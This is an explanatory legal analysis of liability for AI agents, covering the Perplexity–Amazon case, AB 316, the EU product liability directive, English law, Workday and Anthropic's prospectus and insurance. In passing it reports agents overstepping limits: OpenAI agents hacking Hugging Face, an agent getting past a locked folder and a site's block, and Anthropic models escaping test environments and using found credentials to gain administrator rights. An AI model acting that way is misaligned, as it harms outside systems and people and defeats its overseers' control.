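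The judges' treatment of the Californian law is less convincing. That law also covers a person who causes access, and Perplexity's instruction to click on a lamp arguably causes the browser to request the lamp's page. They nevertheless said that the two claims "rise and fall together".

They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to the CFAA even in civil cases, because the law's wording has to mean the same thing there as in a prosecution. If Perplexity had been breaking into Amazon, its users might have been guilty of helping it. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

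### What the ruling left open

The court limited its holding to "access" under the CFAA and to the way Comet's assistant works with Amazon's site. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. The court was also only predicting who would probably win, based on the evidence so far.

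An earlier case shows how much a website's terms can matter. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking, but the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended with an agreed judgment against hiQ for $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

Amazon's terms bind its customers, who agreed to them when they opened their accounts, but they bind Perplexity only if it agreed to them too. Otherwise Amazon would need another claim, such as interference with its contracts, and would have to show that Perplexity led customers to break those contracts. Amazon could more easily close the customers' accounts, but it would lose their business.

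Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. It argued that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had failed to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If that statement was about whether the servers contacted Amazon, the accusation concerns the fact on which the ruling depends.

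Amazon had meanwhile begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Websites often post instructions for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, which lists programs by name. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon could not exclude Muse this way because Muse had given it no name to list. Amazon instead showed customers who sent Muse to its store a pop-up stating that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted.

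A vendor could avoid most such disputes by making its agent identify itself and programming its software not to open sites that have opted out. Its users would then lose access to those sites, which Perplexity went to court to prevent.

### Three changes to the facts

Suppose first that the agent works in a browser on the vendor's servers, so it can keep shopping after the user switches off the laptop. The vendor's computers now contact Amazon directly, so the fourth step of the court's reasoning no longer holds and the case looks more like *Power Ventures*. The vendor would probably be the one accessing Amazon, and once Amazon had clearly refused, the vendor could not rely on its customers' permission. The user would be less likely to count as having accessed the site, but would still have broken Amazon's terms and could in theory face a claim for helping the vendor get in. Vendors therefore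 have a legal reason to run agents on the user's own device, even though Amazon may notice no difference.

An agent that buys something without being asked raises a different problem. For example, a user might ask Comet's assistant only to watch the price of a lamp, and it might order six. The user's browser still contacted Amazon, but if the user didn't ask for an order and nobody at Perplexity wanted one, it is hard to say that anyone intentionally entered the checkout page. Perplexity would be in a weaker position than if the user had requested the order, because the decision, as Cooley reads it, leaves room for liability when an agent has more autonomy. The user's problem is more immediate. Amazon received an ordinary order from a signed-in account and would have a good argument that the sale was binding, so the user might have to return the unwanted lamps or seek the cost from Perplexity.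 Requiring the user's approval before payment would prevent the purchase.

Amazon alleges that Comet's assistant also continued after a block. The Ninth Circuit did not need to decide whether evading the block made the access unauthorised, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon at all. If the same agent had run on Perplexity's servers, the update Perplexity released within 24 hours of the block would have been strong evidence against the company, because people wrote and released it.

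A user who sees Amazon's pop-up and tells the agent to carry on also knows that Amazon objects, but that does not necessarily make the user liable under the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose, and shoppers are allowed to see their own accounts. A single shopper is also unlikely to cause the $5,000 of loss that Amazon would need to sue under the CFAA, so breach of contract would be much easier to show.

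The agent might also look for its own way past the block, as a coding agent did with a locked folder in experiments by Chen and colleagues. If it did so while the user was asleep, neither the user nor the vendor would have decided to bypass the block, so a law that requires intent might not apply to anyone.

### A hacking law that requires intent

The intent problem had already arisen outside shopping. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face "with no direct human instruction", as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) put it in *AI Gone Rogue*. The president of METR later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime, but that an agent may just be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody approved.

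At the same hearing, on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal laws that depend on proving human intent. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Ohm also thought that existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair practices might already cover some of these cases.

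A US court could borrow the approach in *Quoine* and look at what the company's staff knew. This would not help a victim if nobody was monitoring the agent, and a company might gain a legal advantage by not monitoring it.

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may test some of these points. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group is not asking for damages, but for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the claim "completely without merit". OpenAI would find it hard to use the defence that worked for Perplexity, because no customer had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

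*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley summed up his view at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". The Ninth Circuit's worry about ordinary users applies here too. If "operator" included anyone who gives an agent a task, a shopper could face prosecution because an assistant bypassed a barrier the shopper never saw. Ohm's proposal carries less of this risk, since buying a lamp against a shop's wishes injures nobody and damages no critical infrastructure.

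Leaving the matter to website terms also puts users at risk. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, warns that people could accidentally incur serious legal liability if they had to check for permission before visiting each site. But he also asks why the law should not support a refusal as clear as Amazon's, and expects no easy answer.

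## Laws on who answers for an agent's acts: California, the EU and England

Amazon's hacking claim against Perplexity depended on who had intentionally entered its systems. Most claims for compensation do not require intent, but the claimant must still identify a person or company that is legally responsible for what the agent did. California has abolished a defence to such claims, and the European Union has extended strict liability to software. In England, a group of senior lawyers has concluded that judges can decide these claims under existing law.

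### The excuse California abolished

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, usually called AB 316 after the bill that created it, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant, so it covers developers, vendors and deployers. None of them may argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the vote, found no example of a defendant winning with that argument and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. The analysis also repeats a warning from the appropriations committee that removing the defence might encourage more lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with the defence having no known success.

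TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text largely addresses this concern by still allowing a defendant to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to show that someone else was at fault.

If a bookkeeping firm's agent bypasses a failed payment check and pays a client's supplier twice, the firm cannot defend itself against the client's claim by saying that the agent acted autonomously. It can argue that the client had submitted the invoice twice and would have paid twice anyway (causation), that nobody could have expected an agent to bypass the check (foreseeability), or that the vendor had switched off a safeguard (comparative fault).

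A company can no longer defend itself by arguing that its agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable because no careful company would have expected an agent to act that way. The two arguments are similar, and judges will have to separate them.

Under AB 316, the client must still prove that the bookkeeping firm was careless or broke its contract, because the law does not make anyone strictly liable. Baker Botts (2026), a law firm, therefore calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and AB 316 could matter in that case only if OpenAI tried to blame a model's autonomy.

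### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law on manufacturers' strict liability for defective products and expressly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. The new rules cover products first marketed on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction added that day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

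Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. An update or an AI system's own continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. If a vendor moved an agent launched in 2025 to a much more capable model, and this created risks that its first assessment did not cover, the agent would probably come under the new rules from that day.

The Directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, along with any company that builds an agent for its own use or sells someone else's under its own name. If a model is a defective component of the agent, the claimant can sue both the model's developer and the vendor, and recover the whole loss from either. A deployer that only subscribes to an agent is normally not liable under these rules. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorised representative,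 which matters because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

Two exclusions affect agents. Information is not a product, so a false statement in an e-book does not make the e-book defective. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside commercial activity. Volunteers who wrote a free agent program would not be liable, but a company that built the program into a paid product could be.

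### Defects in a system that keeps learning

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Poor performance alone does not make a product defective, so a coding agent that writes slow programs would not qualify, but one that wipes its user's disk may.

A court judging a product's safety must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. According to the recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect lies in software it still controls. It controls the software for as long as it can supply updates. A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers will nearly always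 have that control.

Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a line under the chat window saying that AI makes mistakes would not protect the vendor from liability. But a court cannot find a product defective only because a better version came out later. A vendor can therefore fix its agent without conceding that the earlier version was defective.

Manufacturers still have one important defence, the development-risk defence. It applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. That means the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company itself knew, so when Anthropic or OpenAI publishes a report on agents using credentials that nobody gave them, it weakens every vendor's defence.

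### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a woman in Munich asks an agent on her home computer to tidy a folder, and it deletes 20 years of family photographs. She has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under the old law she would have struggled to prove this, because the vendor had the evidence on its servers.

Under the Directive, she must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her request and a list of what disappeared. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which would probably include the audit log. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The vendor may also have to compile the material into a form she can understand.

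The court presumes that the agent was defective if the vendor withholds the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Deleting photographs is less clearly a malfunction, because the vendor could say that tidying a folder includes removing duplicates.

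Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, once she shows that it is likely. She need not explain how the AI works. The vendor can try to rebut each presumption.

### How much financial loss falls outside

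These generous rules on proof apply only to claims by a natural person, or by someone who acts for that person or has taken over the claim, such as an insurer. The losses must result from death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The table applies these limits to six claimants.

| Claimant | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
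| Passenger who overpaid because of a chatbot's answer | Money | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Company whose agent deleted its live database | Business data and lost sales | No, because it is a company and the data were professional |
| Freelancer whose agent deleted files used for both work and private life | Mixed-use data | No, because any professional use excludes data |
| Freelancer whose agent ruined a printer used for both | Mixed-use property | Yes, because only purely professional property is excluded |
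| Private person whose photographs an agent destroyed | Private data | Yes, if the loss cost money |
| Job applicant whom biased software rejected | A job opportunity | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

A passenger in Moffatt's position would get nothing under the Directive, however clearly the chatbot had misled him. He would have to claim under national contract, negligence or consumer law, which the Directive leaves in place. Neither PocketOS nor the car-rental firms that depended on it could claim under the Directive for the deleted database.

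If a specialist charged the woman in Munich €900 to restore her photographs, she could claim the full amount. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that claimants no longer bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. If she could download the photographs again for free, she would have no material loss to claim. Compensation for her distress would depend on national law. No contract can exclude or cap the vendor's liability to her.

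The Directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. Most of the losses that agents have caused in commerce so far are financial, so strict liability does not cover them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agent causes.

### Twenty-seven national laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late in adopting them. Reed Smith found that by late summer 2026 three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Hesse (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's law applies from 9 December. Austria's consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, but the government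 had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

The delay matters because a private person cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. If the photographs had belonged to someone in Vienna, and Austria still had no new law, she would have to rely on Austrian courts to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible. She might also have a claim against the Austrian state for the delay.

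National laws will also differ once they are passed. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) reports that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and six other countries have chosen to keep the development-risk defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A vendor whose agent had a defect that nobody could have discovered might therefore escape liability in Germany but not in Finland. Finland and Sweden have also used less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that lower a claimant's burden of proof. Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive permits this, because the Directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text.

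### England's answer from existing law

The United Kingdom, no longer an EU member, has no equivalent reform. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted it. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

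The statement is not legally binding, but judges will probably take it seriously. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026), by a member of the expert group for this statement, reports that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The new statement is still only a forecast of how courts will rule. The Law Gazette quotes the taskforce's admission that negligence "does not appear to have been so applied to date" to failures of AI.

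According to the paper, an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. Contracts will usually settle how those companies share a loss, and negligence is the main basis for claims by everyone else.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable in negligence for harm an AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. On that view, much depends on the system's abilities and on how closely someone supervised it, or should have. The developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed than a vendor that builds a product for one narrow task, because it can foresee less about how others will use the model.

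The UKJT legal statement treats misuse by criminals differently. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the statement's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers may misuse a knife but is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. An agent's decision breaks it less easily, since there would then often be nobody else to hold responsible.

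Several companies may share the blame for one loss. A claimant must usually show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. English courts relax this test when several careless parties contributed to the same harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) finds no reason why this approach could not apply to AI.

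Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. The paper concludes that this doctrine cannot apply to an AI system, because another legal person must have committed the wrong. If a clerk carelessly deletes a customer's records, the customer can sue the clerk's employer without proving that managers did anything wrong. But if an agent doing the clerk's job makes the same mistake, the customer may have to prove that someone chose, tested or supervised the agent carelessly.

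The gap has limits. An employer is still vicariously liable for staff who use AI carelessly. Some duties also stay with the company whoever performs them. A hospital, for example, has a duty to treat patients safely, and would probably be liable if an AI system treated them unsafely, even if the hospital had used the system carefully. A company that presents a chatbot as speaking for it will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation, so a customer in Moffatt's position would have a good claim in England. American courts might close the gap more directly by extending employers' liability for their staff to AI agents, which *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests is plausible.

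Strict liability would probably not help the owner of the photographs if she lived in London. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but pure software probably does not count as goods. The same program would fall under the Act if it were part of a household robot. For software alone, she would probably bear the loss herself unless someone else was at fault. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing whether the Act should cover software.

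The statement does not cover contract formation or competition law, so it does not address whether an agent's agreement to sell a car for one dollar is binding, or whether agents running vending machines may fix prices together.

### When the vendor is the employers' agent

English law and the EU Directive both make it hard to hold a vendor liable for biased hiring software, the Directive because it excludes discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California has allowed job applicants to pursue a vendor on a different legal basis. Derek Mobley says Workday's software, which many employers use to screen applications, rejected him because of his race, age and disability. He and four other applicants over forty say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and rarely got an interview.

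US discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. Workday was not the applicants' employer, but in July 2024 the judge accepted that it could plausibly be an agent of the companies using its software. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The degree of automation mattered greatly to this reasoning. A vendor whose software only displayed applications in date order would be much harder to describe as an employer's agent.

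The legal agent here is Workday, not its software. If courts accept this theory, applicants could sue the vendor directly even without a contract, and vendors would face more liability for selling AI agents that can make more decisions.

On 16 May 2025 the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let the age discrimination claims go ahead as a collective action, so other applicants over forty can join. Workday had objected that its software's effects varied between employers, according to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, but the judge thought the common use of its recommendation system was enough at this stage. The group could be very large, as Workday itself estimated that its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

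Bussing (2026) writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a further order on 6 March 2026 changed little. In April the parties were still exchanging evidence, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* (2026). No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or whether Workday was the employers' agent.

### Strict liability or fault?

Supporters of strict liability doubt that judges can say what careful use of AI looks like. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues in its *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) that courts know less about the technology than the companies they would be judging. An essay in Noema adds that a developer who takes the standard precautions is unlikely to be liable in negligence even if its engineers know that those precautions will probably fail.

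Suppose a vendor's agent destroys the private files of 100 customers a year, costing each of them €2,000. Standard testing costs €50,000 and prevents 60 of these losses, worth €120,000. A careful vendor does the testing and, under negligence law, owes nothing for the other 40 losses, so customers bear the remaining €80,000.

Suppose an engineer at the vendor devises a filter that costs €30,000 and would prevent 25 more losses, worth €50,000. A court should in theory call the vendor careless for leaving it out, because the filter costs less than the harm it prevents, but a customer could rarely prove this about a filter that no competitor uses. Under strict liability, the customer would not have to prove carelessness. The vendor would pay for every loss, so it would save €20,000 by installing the filter.

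Fault-based liability has advantages. A company knows that spending on testing and supervising its agents can protect it from liability, and the California Senate analysis says negligence law gives companies a financial reason to do both. Under strict liability, a vendor may pay for harm that customers could have prevented more cheaply, for example by keeping a backup, although the Directive lets courts reduce damages if the claimant was at fault. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could deter companies from using agents. This concern is strongest for financial losses, because one false answer can reach thousands of customers.

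Strict liability and negligence are also more alike than their names suggest. A claimant under the Directive must still show that the product was less safe than the public may expect, which involves some of the same judgements as negligence, and the development-risk defence excuses a company for defects that nobody could have known about. Negligence can come close to strict liability in practice, as it did for Air Canada. Which side has to produce the evidence may matter as much as whether the law requires fault.

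*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from outsiders whom it harms. The case for strict liability is stronger for the outsiders, who never agreed to the risk and cannot inspect the agent's records. It is weakest between two companies that can negotiate who bears a loss. For a consumer who loses money, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the requirement of fault but presume it unless the company can produce its tests and logs, which would let a careful deployer defend itself.

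The European Commission once proposed something similar, an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some for financial loss, but later withdrew it. In October 2026 Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Later that month lawmakers were split over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member told the other lawmakers, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Strict liability has covered exploding chargers since 1985, but the dispute is harder to settle when an agent causes only financial loss.

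## Contracts and insurance: Anthropic's prospectus

Liability law determines whom an injured customer can sue, but who finally pays often depends on contracts and insurance. Anthropic described both from a developer's perspective in its stock market prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026. Reuters had seen the prospectus a month earlier and reported its warnings about agents.

### What Anthropic told investors

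Anthropic warned that customers and users could bring claims over agents that go rogue. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) quotes the company as writing that the agents' "autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm". The agents keep deep access to customers' systems and can run for days at a time. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists deleting data and making payments among the actions that may be hard to reverse.

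Anthropic told investors it was unclear when, or whether, an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it. American law lets software form a contract, as the one-dollar car showed, but a deployer may still dispute a purchase it never wanted. Anthropic also said it was unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. In many US states, strict liability covers defective products but usually not services. The distinction matters less for purely financial losses, because most American courts do not allow strict product liability claims for them.

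The public version of the prospectus lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure-to-warn claims, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that the FTC had sent it a compulsory demand for information in October.

Some of the risks had already materialised. Four Anthropic models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because an error had left the environments connected to the internet. One model, working on a task it could not complete, gained administrator rights over an outsider's system with the help of a password it had come across. It also collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. PocketOS's agent had also responded to an obstacle by using a credential it found.

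### What a risk factor shows

A risk factor describes something that could make an investment lose value. US rules require a company selling shares to the public to list the important ones, but not to estimate how likely each is or what it would cost. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. SpaceX's filing has 38 pages of them out of more than 250.

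Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, says Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The extra pages therefore do not show that Anthropic is the riskier investment. A company can owe investors compensation for leaving an important risk out of its registration statement, even by an honest mistake, while an unnecessary warning does it very little harm. Regulators do not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. The filing is therefore good evidence of the claims Anthropic thinks it could face, but weak evidence of how often they will arise or succeed.

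A claimant could still cite the filing in court, because Anthropic would struggle to argue that a deleted database was unforeseeable after warning investors about deleted data. A deployer would also struggle to argue this, since the warning is public.

Anthropic went ahead with the sale despite the warnings. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and offered about 956 million of them itself, enough to raise some $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

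### Standard terms and their limits

Under an "as is" clause, a vendor makes no promise that its product will work correctly or suit the customer's purpose. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms made customers responsible for evaluating whether outputs were appropriate for their use. But an agent may take an action, such as cancelling an order, before the customer has a chance to evaluate it.

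A liability cap limits what a vendor will pay, however large the loss. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. The site describes a similar cap in the terms for businesses that build on Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Salesforce have also used 12 months' fees as the cap in their standard business contracts, so a deployer may gain little by changing vendor. The deployer should check whether the clause counts fees already paid or all fees due under the contract.

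Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid customers to use its services, or its agents' actions, to gain unauthorised access to a system or deceive anyone. If an agent used a password it had found, Anthropic could argue that the customer had broken this rule, and the customer would reply that they had not asked the agent to use the password. ConductAtlas reads the terms as an agreement by users to take full responsibility for the consequences of such actions, but notes that the law is unsettled. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for an unforeseen result.

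An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for claims that other people bring against them. AI vendors commonly indemnify business customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright, but seldom cover what an agent does with the customer's own accounts. A large customer may be able to negotiate more coverage. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for. The settlement was over books Anthropic had copied and did not involve an agent.

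Anthropic told investors that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents. Many US states will not let a company limit its liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and in England a limit in a business's standard terms generally has to be reasonable. Even an enforceable cap can be inadequate, because it binds only those who agreed to it. The owner of the system that Anthropic's model took over during testing had presumably not agreed to one.

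Vendors can also reduce their exposure through product design. Anthropic sells a version of Claude for financial advisers, and Almazora reports that investment recommendations, client communications and other regulated work still require human approval. An adviser who approves a bad recommendation takes responsibility for it, which makes a claim against Anthropic harder.

### A $2 million loss on a $60,000 contract

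Suppose a furniture maker pays a vendor $60,000 a year, in advance, for an agent that manages its orders. In the tenth month, the agent encounters an error in the stock system, mistakes several thousand orders for duplicates, and cancels them. Hotels whose furniture does not arrive claim $1.2 million for delayed openings. The furniture maker also loses $500,000 in sales and spends $300,000 restoring its records.

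With a cap of 12 months' fees, the vendor pays at most $60,000, or 3 per cent of the loss, and the furniture maker bears at least $1.94 million. If the clause counted only fees already paid and the furniture maker had made nine monthly payments of $5,000, the cap would be $45,000. Many contracts also exclude lost profits, but that would not reduce the vendor's payment here because the remaining losses are far above the cap. The hotels never agreed to the vendor's terms, so they can claim the full $1.2 million from the furniture maker unless their contracts with it set a limit.

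The vendor has a fair reason for the cap. If one customer in a hundred suffered such a loss each year, unlimited liability would cost the vendor an average of $20,000 per customer, a third of the fee. It would have to raise prices, so careful customers would pay for the losses of careless ones. The vendor also does not decide what the agent is allowed to do in the customer's systems. The furniture maker could have required approval for any cancellation of more than ten orders.

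But the furniture maker cannot inspect or retrain the model, and a vendor that risks only $60,000 has little financial reason to spend much on preventing a $2 million loss. A higher cap would give the vendor more reason to do so without exposing it to unlimited claims. If the cap were five times the annual fee, the vendor would pay $300,000 of that loss, and the furniture maker would still need insurance for the remaining $1.7 million.

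### Which existing policies might pay

Businesses usually buy separate policies for different kinds of loss, and insurers designed most of these policies before companies used AI agents. Wording varies between insurers, so the table gives only the usual position.

| Policy | Usual cover | Agent error it might cover | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, damage to physical property, defamation | A false article about a named person | Data is usually not physical property |
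| Professional liability | Clients' financial losses from mistakes in a service | An invented permit in a report on a factory | The work must be part of the insured service |
| Cyber | Data recovery, outages and privacy claims after a security failure | A deleted database | An agent with a valid password may not count as a security failure |
| Crime | Theft and some kinds of fraud | A payment to a fraudulent supplier | The policy may require a dishonest employee or a deceived one |
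| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against a company's managers | A shareholder claim over poor supervision of agents | It does not pay the company's ordinary business losses |

The general liability insurance in the first row would probably not cover the insulation company that kept calling people who had refused, because these policies commonly exclude claims under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

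Many policies do not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", and it worries them because American courts generally read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. An insurer may therefore have to pay for an agent's mistakes even if it never included that risk in its premiums.

### The exclusions of 2026 and the new AI policies

Insurers responded by writing exclusions. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising out of generative AI, while a narrower one keeps cover for injury and property damage. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes systems trained on data that can create content or responses, so it applies to almost any agent built on a language model. The insurer W. R. Berkley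 drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

Suppose the furniture maker has a professional liability policy that covers the hotels' claims up to $1 million. The insurer pays $1 million, the vendor pays $60,000, and the furniture maker pays the remaining $940,000. If the insurer had added an exclusion like Berkley's at the last renewal, the furniture maker would pay $1.94 million. A deployer should therefore check its renewal documents for such an exclusion before it gives an agent access to anything valuable.

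Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm that assesses AI systems, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers claims that arise because a system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. For example, the share of questions a support agent answers correctly might fall from 95 per cent to 85 per cent, tripling its error rate.

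Under that condition, a deployer has no cover if its agent has invented company policies at the same rate since its first day, because the agent has not deteriorated. A customer the agent misled might still have a good claim against the deployer. Other insurers want a safety audit or certification before they will cover an agent, and the deployers that can least afford a loss may also be the least able to meet that requirement.

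### One fault, a thousand claims

Insurers worry more about many losses at once than about a single large one. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's error that led to 10,000 losses.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $2 million loss. The average cost is $20 million a year, so the insurer needs $20,000 from each deployer before expenses and profit. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten a year, and a year with more than 20 would occur less than once in 600 years. Reserves of $40 million, enough for 20 losses, would nearly always be sufficient.

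Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and that the only danger is a faulty update that makes them all fail together. If such an update comes once in a hundred years on average, the average cost is still $20 million a year. But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in the bad year it owes $2 billion. That is a century's worth of premiums, and few insurers could survive paying it.

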